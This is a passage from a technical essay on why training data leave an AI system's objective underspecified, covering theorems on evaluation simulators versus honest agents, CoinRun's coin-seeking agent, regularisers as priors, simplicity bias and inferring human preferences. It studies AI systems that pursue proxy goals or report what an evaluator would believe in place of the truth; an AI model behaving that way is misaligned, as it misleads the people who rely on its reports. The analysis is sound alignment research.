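In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about such ties. They study how to train a system to report honestly what it believes, including about matters its developers cannot check.

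In one of their examples, developers train a system to predict whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are correct. The system could learn to give the correct label or the label the engineer would give, and both policies are optimal in training. They give different labels to code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where the developers would most want the system's help.

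The formal version uses a set S of training distributions and a utility U, which plays the part of the reward. An agent is robustly capable on S if its policy is optimal for U on every distribution in S. Friedl and colleagues then define two relations between U and another utility Ũ:

- The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, on every distribution in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
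- Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is some distribution on which every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. They set no threshold for "very badly".

Their Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent robustly capable on S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralises by pursuing Ũ in new conditions.

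The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every distribution. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U on S, so the strategy may output it. Because of the divergence, on some distribution outside S it does very badly by U while still doing perfectly by Ũ. In the code example, U rewards correct labels, Ũ rewards agreement with the engineer, and the distribution outside S consists of code with subtle faults.

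Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. Friedl and colleagues call an agent an evaluation simulator if it gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe to be true. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make some on another distribution. Even with perfect feedback during training, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

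The situation is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, according to their Theorem 5.1. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one type of fault, which occurs in 10 of 1,000 pieces of code. An evaluation simulator agrees with all 1,000 labels, but an honest agent that can see the fault agrees with only 990. The honest agent scores worse in training, rather than tying as in Theorem 5.2, so this is what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure.

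Theorem 5.2 shows only that training "may output" the simulator. It gives no probability, so it holds whether the simulator appears once in a million runs or in nearly every run. In CoinRun, training repeatedly produced the agent that ran to the right, so the unintended objective was far more likely than the intended one. Another task or network could favour the intended objective just as consistently.

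Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers only training strategies that are indifferent between two agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, the strategy may output either. Indifference therefore depends on what the developers know as well as on how training works. A training method might have an inductive bias that always leads to the honest agent, and the theorem would still apply to developers who had no way of knowing that. The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as ruling out certainty for any strategy that relies on feedback about behaviour alone. Developers could escape the theorem with a strategy known to favour the honest agent, but whether a regulariser could provide one is a further question.

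### Whether a network has an objective to identify

A sceptic might reply that nothing inside a neural network corresponds to the word "objective", so training can't pick the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun work gives this view some support. They say it does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and they found that two parts of their system favoured different things.

One part of the network, the actor, chooses actions. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was near the wall at the end of a level, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through that wall. If the actor's choices had matched the critic's estimates, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Instead,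 it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, so the network as a whole had no single objective.

Two goals can be tied as solutions even if there is no fact about which one the system has. Shah and colleagues count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well in a given setting, whether or not the system represents the goal or wants anything. By this definition, the agent's behaviour in training was consistent with both "go right" and "get the coin", but its behaviour in the test was consistent only with "go right".

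Friedl and colleagues' lemma also has a version that refers only to behaviour and assumes nothing about the system's internals. If two policies act identically in every training situation but only one behaves badly elsewhere, and training may output either, then it may output the one that behaves badly.

Without objectives, however, there is less reason to expect competent failures, as the maze with blue doors showed. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell from behaviour whether an agent is pursuing a goal or acting from habit. They compare how probable a path would be if the agent were seeking some goal with how probable it would be if the agent followed a fixed rule linking each observation to an action. In a small grid world, a path that headed for the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-seeker, while a path that followed a memorised route, with random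 moves wherever the route gave no guidance, had a probability of about 7%. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it illustrates their definition but does not establish whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing a goal.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how far an observer can predict a system in new conditions from its behaviour alone. They assume the system acts as if it had a model of the world and chose the action with the best expected result, but make no claim about how it works inside.

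In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and it has learned exactly how each one works in its training population. Treatment 0 succeeds for 40% of patients there and treatment 1 for 60%. The developers now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything in the training data. Working through their equations for the new patients gives these success rates:

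| Model of the world | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

A system that acts on the first model will choose treatment 1, and one that acts on the second will choose treatment 0, though both have the objective of making patients well. So even an observer who knows the objective can't predict the choice, because behaviour in training doesn't determine the system's implied beliefs about the world, just as it doesn't determine the objective.

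Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action by the system after a change that fixes a variable at a known value. Ruling out an action is generally easier if that value was common in training, and observations from several environments narrow the possibilities further. But if the observer and the system know only that some variable will behave differently, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

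A proxy objective adds to the uncertainty. Bellot and colleagues measure this uncertainty by the smallest advantage that one treatment could have over the other in the system's own estimation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one's smallest possible advantage is above zero. For the patients on the second drug, an observer who knows the objective gets −0.4 for treatment 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0. If the system instead pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the medical marker at least 90% of the time when the marker shows that a patient is well, these values fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer assumes nothing about how the proxy relates to the marker, both fall to −1, and the training record provides no information about which treatment the system will choose.

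## The argument that a generic regulariser cannot find the intended objective

Two teams could train the CoinRun agent, one to collect coins and the other to run to the end of the level. In all 100,000 training levels the coin is at the end, so both teams would give the same reward at the same moments. If they also use the same network, regulariser and random seed, they will get the same agent. Touching the coin ends the level, so if the coin is elsewhere, the agent can achieve only one of the two goals.

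The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training leaves at least two objectives tied, the intended one and a proxy that calls for different behaviour in deployment.
2. When objectives fit the training data equally well, the regulariser settles which of them the procedure returns.
3. A generic regulariser ranks objectives by properties such as the size of the weights, and it would rank them the same way if the designers had intended the proxy.
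4. Therefore the procedure returns the same objective whichever one the designers intended, and its choice is no evidence of what they intended.

The conclusion allows that a regulariser may happen to favour the intended objective, in which case training may return that objective every time. But the designers can't tell from the result whether this has happened. The procedure was just as likely to return the same objective if they had wanted the other one, so the result should not change how likely they think it is that the regulariser favours the objective they intended.

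Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) make the same point about predictors in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They write that regularisation and cross-validation encourage a predictor to do well on new cases from the training distribution. All the tied predictors already do that, so the training data are not enough to choose between them.

Premise 2 is a slight simplification, since the starting weights and the optimiser also influence the choice. But they are generic in the same way, so the argument applies to them too.

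### What makes a regulariser generic

A generic regulariser uses no information about the intended objective or the deployment distribution. To apply this definition to a particular tie, we can ask whether the designers would have a reason to alter the regulariser if they wanted the other tied rule and the training data stayed the same. If they would, the regulariser uses information about what they want. Weight decay is generic by this test, because designers who wanted brown envelopes in a post room's accounts tray would have no reason to penalise weights differently from designers who wanted invoices there.

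Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, is harder to classify because it can be generic or informed. Suppose the post room scans its letters and adds copies tilted by a few degrees. The tilt changes neither the colour of the envelope nor what is inside, so either post room could add these copies, and the augmentation is generic for this tie. Suppose instead that the post room adds copies with recoloured envelopes and keeps the original tray as the right answer. The envelope rule gets those copies wrong, which breaks the tie. A post room that wanted the envelope rule would never add them. This augmentation is informed, because somebody had to know that colour should not matter.

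The same augmentation can also be generic for one tie and informed for another. Blurred copies don't help separate envelope colour from contents, but they do help separate an object's outline from its fine texture.

If engineers choose the penalty's strength, λ, by performance on held-out cases from the training distribution, they don't learn which of the tied rules is the intended one, because those rules score alike there. If they use a shifted validation set, as Koh and colleagues did, they add information about deployment.

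Engineers can also compute a penalty on unlabelled cases from deployment. Such a penalty is informed about the deployment distribution but may still reveal nothing about the intention. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, illustrate this with points on a plane, where the right label depends on either a point's horizontal position or its vertical position, and the learner has to find out which. They describe three situations:

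- Horizontal position does a poor job of sorting the training points. Labelled training data are then enough to rule it out.
- Both positions sort the training points well, but the horizontal positions of the deployment points are unlike any in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues assume that the right feature makes new cases resemble old ones, so unlabelled deployment points rule out horizontal position.
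- Both positions sort the training points well and make the new points resemble old ones, but they give the new points conflicting labels. Only labelled deployment points can settle the matter, though a few may be enough.

They prove that no learner can reliably succeed in the last situation. For any learner, some labelling of the deployment cases fits everything the learner has seen, yet the learner keeps failing on it with some fixed probability, however many labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases it receives. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, labelled training data alone are enough if every feature that preserves the best possible accuracy in training also carries over to deployment. Premise 1 is false in that case, because nothing harmful does as well in training as the right answer.

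### Two features that always agree

Weight decay set the post room's two weights to (½, ½) because both features used the same scale, 0 or 1. When features have units, the choice of unit changes their scale and can therefore change the weights that weight decay selects.

Suppose a courier wants a model that prices parcels. Its training data come from a shop that sells ceramic tiles in boxes with a fixed base, and each parcel happens to weigh one kilogram for every centimetre of its height. A parcel that weighs 7 kg and stands 7 cm high costs £7. The model is

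price = w₁ × weight + w₂ × height

and every pair with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the data perfectly. The courier might have meant to charge by weight, which is the pair (1, 0), or by bulk, which is (0, 1). The pair with the smallest sum of squares is (0.5, 0.5).

If a clerk records height in millimetres instead, the height values become ten times larger and a perfect fit requires w₁ + 10w₂ = 1. The smallest-norm pair is now w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101. Height therefore accounts for 10 × 10/101, or about 99%, of the price of every training parcel, although the parcels and the courier's wishes have not changed.

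If a change of units multiplies the weight figures by a and the height figures by b, the perfect fits lie on the line aw₁ + bw₂ = 1. The point on this line closest to (0, 0) is (a, b)/(a² + b²), so the share of the price that comes from height is b²/(a² + b²). The scales are squared, so if one is ten times the other, its share is a hundred times as large.

The choice has no effect on tiles, but it matters when the shop starts selling duvets. A duvet weighs 2 kg and its box is 40 cm high, so delivery should cost £2 if the courier charges by weight and £40 if it charges by height.

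| Weight recorded in | Height recorded in | Share of a tile parcel's price due to height | Price of the duvet | Error if weight should set the price | Error if height should set the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kilograms | centimetres | 50% | £21.00 | £19.00 | £19.00 |
| kilograms | millimetres | 99% | £39.62 | £37.62 | £0.38 |
| hundreds of grams | centimetres | 1% | £2.38 | £0.38 | £37.62 |
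| grams | centimetres | 0.0001% | £2.00 | £0.00 | £38.00 |

A sparsity penalty is even more sensitive to units. With weight in kilograms and height in millimetres, the coefficients have a total absolute value of only 0.1 when pricing by height alone, compared with 1 when pricing by weight alone. The penalty therefore selects pricing by height alone, and the duvet costs £40.

Engineers usually avoid this problem by standardising their features, dividing each by its spread in the training data. Weight and height then have the same scale whatever the units, and weight decay always returns the equal split. This removes the clerk's influence, but an equal split is no closer to what the courier wanted, and the split still depends on which columns the data contain. If the records also list each box's volume, which is proportional to height because the boxes share a base, weight decay divides the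 price equally between three standardised features. Because two of them measure bulk, the duvet's price rises from £21 to £27.33.

Duplicates of this kind can be hard to spot in real data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps from hospital records used to predict acute kidney injury. A model trained on the remaining data performed about as well as the models that had the time stamps. A small extra output layer, which had no influence on the rest of the network, could still predict the time of day with 85% accuracy, so other entries in the records must have carried much of the same information.

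D'Amour and colleagues also regularised their genetic scores, which transferred unpredictably to a new population. They grouped 4,054 genetic variants into 129 clusters of closely correlated variants and built each score from one variant per cluster. They fitted every score with a penalty on squared weights and tuned its strength by cross-validation on the training population. The penalty could shrink a variant's weight but could not change which variant the score used from each cluster, so it could not undo a choice that transferred badly.

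An engineer who knows that weight should set the price could deliberately record it in grams. Weight decay would then give almost exactly the right price for the duvet. But the choice of units would encode the engineer's knowledge, since a courier that wanted to charge by bulk would have chosen different units. By the test above, the regulariser would no longer be generic.

### Two worlds with the same training data

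In every row of the table, the two errors add up to £38, the difference between the two rules' prices for the duvet. Changing the units reduces the error under one possible intention and increases it by the same amount under the other. Any procedure whose price lies between the two gives the same total, and a price outside that range gives a larger one.

A similar bound holds for predictors that choose between labels. Let f and g be two rules that agree on all the training data. In world F the designers intended f, and in world G they intended g. The training data, the penalty and its strength are the same in both worlds. The procedure therefore returns the same predictor h in both, provided that any random choices also come out the same. Over the deployment distribution, define

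e_F = P(h(x) ≠ f(x)), the error rate in world F

e_G = P(h(x) ≠ g(x)), the error rate in world G

D = P(f(x) ≠ g(x)), the rate at which the rules disagree

Take any case where f and g give different answers. The answer from h can match at most one of them, so h makes a mistake on this case in at least one world. Every case of disagreement therefore counts towards e_F, e_G or both, which gives

e_F + e_G ≥ D

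If the rules disagree on 30% of deployment cases, the error rates in the two worlds add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is 15% or higher. If the procedure makes random choices, the 30% bound holds for each random seed and therefore for the average over seeds.

This derivation does not require the procedure to be indifferent between f and g. The theorems of Friedl and colleagues cover only training strategies that are indifferent between capable agents, but a regularised procedure may always prefer the same one. For example, if weight decay always returns g, then e_G = 0 and e_F = D, so the sum is still D.

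For policies, the corresponding quantity is the shortfall, the difference between the best achievable expected reward and the policy's expected reward. If collecting the coin is worth 10 points to one team, reaching the end is worth 10 to the other, and the agent can do only one, the two teams' shortfalls add up to at least 10. When a single course of action fully satisfies both objectives, the minimum total is zero and the tie need not do any harm.

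Versions of this reasoning have been part of learning theory for years. A short proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, considers a region of inputs that never occurs in training. Two problems can share all their training observations and differ in that region, so a learner that sees only training data must return the same predictor for both and be wrong there for at least one. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied learners that also receive unlabelled deployment cases. They examined three assumptions that might make learning possible:

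- The unlabelled cases in training and deployment are similar.
- Some available predictor has a low error on both.
- The right answer to any given case is the same in training and deployment.

In the maze with blue doors, the first assumption fails because the agent never saw a blue door in training. The other two can still hold, since the designers want the agent to reach doors in both settings, and an agent that does so would succeed in both. Ben David and colleagues prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under those two assumptions alone. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the error in their construction can exceed one half with a probability of more than one half.

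Ben David and colleagues also examined reweighting, in which the learner gives more weight to training cases that resemble the deployment cases. They found pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, but reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other, so an engineer could not tell from the data which to expect.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, show that learning can fail with only three candidate rules. If each rule labels every input yes or no, at least two of the three must agree on any given input. There are only three pairs of rules, so if there are infinitely many possible inputs, some pair must agree on infinitely many of them. A training set chosen from those inputs can't separate that pair, however large it is, and every learner fails for at least one of the two rules.

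The same paper also contains a result that seems to favour regularisers. It concerns a learner that goes through the candidate rules in a fixed order, which is a purely generic preference, and always returns the first one that fits the data so far. Yang and colleagues prove that if this learner eventually sees the right answer to every possible input, it will settle on the right rule after finitely many steps, wherever that rule is in the order. This is because each earlier rule differs from the right one on some input, and the data will eventually include that input.

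The learner rejects wrong rules by seeing cases that distinguish them from the right one, so this result doesn't help when training never includes such cases. The learner also can't always tell when it has found the right rule. Suppose the candidates are "no letter is forged" and, for each letter in an endless series, "only that letter is forged". If no letter is forged, a learner that lists that rule first is right from the start. But after a million genuine letters, infinitely many alternatives still fit, and the learner would give the same answer if letter 1,000,001 were the forged one.

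A learner may also avoid the two-world bound by declining to answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes an approach in which a learner with unlabelled deployment cases must either return a predictor with low error or reject those cases. In the duvet example, rejecting a case would mean asking the courier for a price. The drawback is that the system does less of the work.

### When the tie is not exact

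A practising engineer may object that exact ties are rare. Real training data are large and messy, so at least one invoice will come in a white envelope instead of a brown one. Premise 1 would then be, strictly speaking, false, and the data would favour the intended rule.

Whether distinguishing cases in the training data help depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose they make up 0.001 of the data, and the proxy has a loss of 1 on each while the intended rule has a loss of 0. The proxy's average loss is then higher by 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. If its smaller weights make its penalty term 0.005 lower, its total is 0.004 lower, and the procedure selects the proxy even though the intended rule fits the training data better.

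Training would select the intended rule if distinguishing cases made up more than 0.5% of the data, or if λ were less than a fifth as large. A penalty that favours the intended rule would instead strengthen the small signal in the data. The argument against generic regularisers therefore also applies when two rules fit the data almost equally well, provided the difference in penalty outweighs the difference in loss.

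Held-out tests might reveal the problem, but the difference in error rate is only 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. That is about the standard deviation between the ImageNet models that differed only in their random seed. A training set of only 1,000 cases has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no distinguishing case.

An agent doesn't always learn the proxy when the proxy and the intended objective earn nearly the same reward in training. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures, so the entropy bonus evidently did not outweigh the small difference in reward.

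Training minimises an average, so rare cases count for little. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent which approximately maximises expected reward can still pursue a proxy goal in new environments, whereas one that minimises its worst expected shortfall can't. The approximation matters because a policy can fall short of the maximum by a tiny amount, with the entire shortfall occurring in the rare cases where the goals differ.

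### A penalty as a prior belief

The two-world bound treats both worlds alike, but the designers may have good reason to think one is more likely. Suppose world F has probability p. A procedure that returns f has an expected error of (1 − p)D, and one that returns g has an expected error of pD. With D = 30% and p = 0.9, the expected error is 3% for f and 27% for g. A regulariser that favours the more likely intention is therefore useful, even though its choice gives the designers no new evidence about which intention is correct.

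Regularisers have a standard interpretation along these lines. Suppose the loss on each case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the right answer. With n training cases, the probability of all the right answers under rule f is exp(−nL(f)). Minimising L(f) + λΩ(f) is then the same as maximising

exp(−nL(f)) × exp(−nλΩ(f))

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to the probability of the data under that hypothesis multiplied by the prior, which is the hypothesis's probability before seeing the data. A regularisation penalty acts as the prior. For weight decay, the prior on each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, so the penalty amounts to assuming that small weights are more likely than large ones.

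When f and g fit the data equally well, the first factor cancels, and the odds of f against g are

exp(nλ[Ω(g) − Ω(f)])

These odds come entirely from the prior. If they match how often rules like f are the intended ones, choosing the rule with the lowest penalty gives the best chance of picking the intended rule.

This reading changes what premise 3 has to establish. Calling the property that a generic regulariser ranks by "unrelated to what was intended" can mean either of two things. It can mean that nobody used the intention in defining the property, which is true of every generic penalty. It can also mean that the property is no more common among intended rules than among proxies, which is an empirical claim and could be false if, for instance, people tend to want simple things. The numbered argument needs only the first meaning to show that the regulariser's choice is no new evidence.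 Concluding that the regulariser does no better than a coin toss requires the second as well.

Few engineers would endorse the priors that their penalties imply. If a model predicts postage from weight in kilograms and height in millimetres, weight decay puts the same Gaussian prior on the charge per kilogram and the charge per millimetre. This treats £1 per millimetre, or £10 per centimetre, as being as plausible as £1 per kilogram, though the clerk who chose millimetres held no such belief about postage.

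In the near-tie example, with 10,000 training cases and a penalty saving of 0.005, the implied prior odds in favour of the proxy are e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹ to one. The roughly ten distinguishing cases in the data shift the odds towards the intended rule by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That would outweigh any ordinary prior preference for the proxy, but here the proxy remains heavily favoured. If λ stays fixed as the data grow, the implied prior becomes more extreme with every added case. A designer with a fixed prior belief would have to reduce λ in proportion to 1/n.

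Data can determine far more with a correct prior than without one. Yang and colleagues cite a result about finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. If the right rule is a machine with at most q states, knowing which strings of up to 2q − 2 symbols it accepts is enough to determine its output for strings of every length. For example, a machine that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s needs two states, so its outputs for strings of up to two symbols distinguish it from all other rules that a machine of that size can compute.

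This guarantee holds only if the right rule is that simple and training covered all the short strings, and a regulariser can't ensure either. Yang and colleagues also prove that, for any infinite list of rules sorted by some measure of complexity, the cases can be ordered so that the amount of data needed grows arbitrarily fast. A simplicity assumption that works when training runs from short strings to long ones may not work when it runs from easy theorems to hard ones.

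### Less variance, but the same tie

Regularisation also reduces variance, which is how much the fitted rule changes from one sample of training data to the next. It does so even when rules are tied, and the reduction can be large, as in the courier's model.

Suppose the tile parcels' heights and weights don't match exactly but differ at random by about a hundredth of a centimetre, and the prices contain random errors of about 10 pence. The courier charges by weight, so the true pair is (1, 0). With 100 parcels, the data fix the sum w₁ + w₂ very well. The only information about how to divide it comes from the tiny mismatches, and the standard error of w₂ is

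0.10 / (√100 × 0.01) = 1

The duvet's price is close to 2 + 38w₂, because its height figure exceeds its weight figure by 38. Without a penalty, the price averages £2 over many samples but has a standard deviation of £38, so it could easily be £40 or negative. With weight decay at λ = 0.01, the pair stays close to (½, ½) and the price is about £21 every time. The average squared error falls from 38² = 1,444 to about 19² = 361, so a courier that had to rely on 100 tile parcels would do better with the penalty.

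The stable price is still £19 too high. With 10,000 parcels, the standard error of w₂ falls to 0.1, and the unpenalised price comes within about £3.80 of the right one. The penalised price stays near £21 if λ is unchanged. Retraining on fresh samples would not reveal the error, because the penalised model's prices hardly vary from one sample to the next.

Nor does choosing the smallest weights always lead to the same function. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer, in which the weights W into the hidden layer are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights θ:

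f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. With more hidden units than training cases, many choices of θ fit the data perfectly, and the procedure takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. The right answer is a linear function of the input.

They analysed the limit in which the numbers of training cases, hidden units and input dimensions all grow in fixed proportion. Two networks with independent random W have practically the same average error on the training distribution. But over a wide range of network sizes, their mistakes are nearly uncorrelated, so knowing where one network errs barely helps predict where the other does. Each has the smallest weights possible for its own hidden layer. The random hidden layer has the same effect as the clerk's choice of units, because it determines which function counts as having small weights.

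D'Amour and colleagues then added a small constant shift to every test input, in a direction chosen to change one network's output but not the right answers. The shift roughly tripled that network's average squared error but barely affected an independent network. Simulations with 80 input dimensions matched the theory.

The shift in this experiment is deliberately chosen to harm one network, and designing it requires knowing that network's weights. A shift that arose by chance would be unlikely to point in such a damaging direction, and real deployment conditions may contain nothing like it. But the independent network also has a vulnerable direction, and both networks have equally good scores and the smallest weights available to them. Choosing between them would require knowing which way the inputs will shift.

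## Whether simple or stable solutions tend to be the intended ones

A generic regulariser could still serve designers well if people mostly intend simple or stable objectives, but whether they do is an empirical question.

### Why simplicity might be a good guide

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias and have often used it to explain why the networks generalise. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes this view as an application of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

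Grokking is a clear case where a generic penalty leads a network to the right rule. A network that groks memorises its training cases, stays near chance on held-out cases for a long time, and then abruptly becomes accurate on those too. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97 or 113. The networks learned to do this when trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, but only memorised the training cases without regularisation.

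Harwani also analysed a small network built by hand. Its input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. One solution memorises the training cases, using a separate hidden unit for each, and outputs zero for all other inputs. Another has four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and gets every input right. With d = 10 and the scale of the weights set to 1, the squared weights of each memorising unit sum to 92, so those for 100 training cases sum to 9,200. The squared weights of the four shared units sum to only 16, however many training cases there are. Weight decay therefore strongly favours the intended solution.

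Held-out cases would also have exposed the memorising network, so weight decay is serving its original purpose here, which is to reduce overfitting. It works less well when both rules pass the held-out test. Suppose that the third number always equals the second in training. A network that multiplies the first and third numbers then fits every case, and the sum of its squared weights is also 16. A third network divides its weight equally between the second and third numbers, which lowers the sum to 14, but it outputs zero whenever the two differ.

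Pretraining might make the simplest solution more likely to be the intended one, because the length of a description depends on which concepts are already available. "Invoices go to accounts" is a short instruction for a clerk who knows what an invoice is. A clerk who didn't know would need a long explanation, and a proxy such as "brown envelopes go to accounts" would be much shorter. A language model pretrained on a lot of human writing may already represent honesty, or what a person asking a question wants. Fine-tuning could then reach the intended objective with a small change to the weights, whereas a proxy might need an extra condition.

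Suppose a prior halves the probability of a rule for each additional bit in its description. If the intended objective takes 10 bits and the proxy takes those 10 plus 10 more for an exception, the prior favours the intended objective by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one. This is the best case, because it assumes that the proxy is the rule that needs the exception.

### When the shortcut is simpler

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the opposite case with the task of telling white swans from bears. A rule based only on colour is simple and usually right but fails on polar bears, while a more complicated rule based on shape is almost always right.

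They built artificial datasets and defined the simplicity of each feature exactly, by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. In one dataset, each case has 50 coordinates. On the first coordinate, the positive cases lie on one side of a gap and the negative cases on the other, so one cut separates them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 coordinates alone determines the label.

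Shuffling the values of the first coordinate between cases reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 made no difference, so the networks had used only the first. Networks trained on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck likewise used only the digit.

The bias persisted even when it made the networks less accurate. In another dataset, the first coordinate was uninformative for 10% of cases, so a rule based on it could reach only 95% accuracy, while a rule based on a banded coordinate could reach 100%. The networks still relied on the first coordinate alone.

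A boundary that used all the features would lie further from the nearest cases, so small changes to an input would be less likely to change the answer. Simplicity and stability can therefore favour different solutions. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, did not remove the bias on these datasets, and neither did averaging the outputs of several networks.

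Shah, Tamuly and colleagues designed the datasets to show the effect, and only conjecture that it holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* argues that the bias can do harm when one group's cases are more complex for the model than another's, even if there is no obvious shortcut and each group has the same amount of data.

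### Separating a person's values from their errors

Any formal measure of simplicity also needs a language for describing things. The most general measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. One can invent a language that expresses any given proxy in a single symbol.

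Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a problem that remains even in reasonable languages. They studied a machine that tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. Because people make mistakes, their behaviour depends on both a reward R, which represents what they value, and a planner p, which turns that reward into actions and includes their biases. The observed policy is π = p(R). For example, somebody who buys lottery tickets every week may enjoy the suspense, or may want money and misjudge the odds.

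In Amin and Singh's work on inverse reinforcement learning, an observer could settle such questions by watching an agent in well-chosen environments, but only because the agent acted optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Every possible reward fits this behaviour if combined with a suitable planner. They then ask whether preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward would find the right one. Their argument has four steps:

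1. Any pair that fits the behaviour yields the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. Short programs can turn the policy into degenerate pairs, which reveal nothing about the person's values. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner follows the policy regardless. In another, the reward is 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.
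3. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits, where c is small in any language that can express the steps briefly.
4. Another short program reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two changes cancel, so the new pair fits the same behaviour, and its complexity is within c bits of the original's.

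If the original pair describes a person who wants to be healthy and mostly acts accordingly, the reversed pair describes someone who wants to be ill but consistently fails to act on that wish. A machine that accepted the reversed description and tried to give the person what they supposedly wanted would make them ill. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as part of its complexity does not solve the problem.

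"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that bad explanations of an agent's behaviour are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but only conjectures that the reasonable explanation is substantially more complex. The support for the conjecture is informal. A reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, people disagree about what counts as rational, and centuries of work have not produced a simple method for separating values from errors.

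A defender of Occam's razor can reply that a complex explanation may still be the simplest one available. Human behaviour is complex, and the shortest program that generates it might work by computing the person's actual values and habits. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program plus a few extra instructions, so the reasonable pair would be slightly shorter. The argument from degenerate pairs would also seem to undermine physics, because one can replace any set of laws and initial conditions with a single "law" that lists everything that happens.

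The comparison with physics is imperfect, since physicists use simplicity to predict events, whereas the machine can already predict everything the person will do. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes between attributing preferences to people to predict them and attributing preferences to satisfy them. A reasonable pair also contains information about how far the person falls short in each situation. This information makes the pair more complex unless some short program can derive it from the behaviour, and nobody has found one.

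Even if the defender is right, simplicity favours the reasonable pair over its reverse by at most c bits. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a practical regulariser has to use a rough substitute, such as the size of the weights, and an error of a few bits in that substitute could reverse the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people nevertheless judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, and they take this as evidence that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. A penalty that encoded those assumptions would add information that simplicity alone does not provide.

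### Flat minima under shifted conditions

A preference for stability could still help where simplicity doesn't. The usual explanation of why flat minima help, as *ZENITH* (2026) presents it, treats the loss on test data as the training loss with its minimum moved slightly. If training ends at weights θ and the displacement is Δ, then

test loss ≈ L(θ + Δ) ≤ L(θ) + ½ λ_max ‖Δ‖²

approximately, where λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the training loss at θ. A flatter minimum has a smaller λ_max, so the same displacement costs less. The derivation assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution and differ only because each is a finite sample. That assumption fails when a maze's red doors turn blue.

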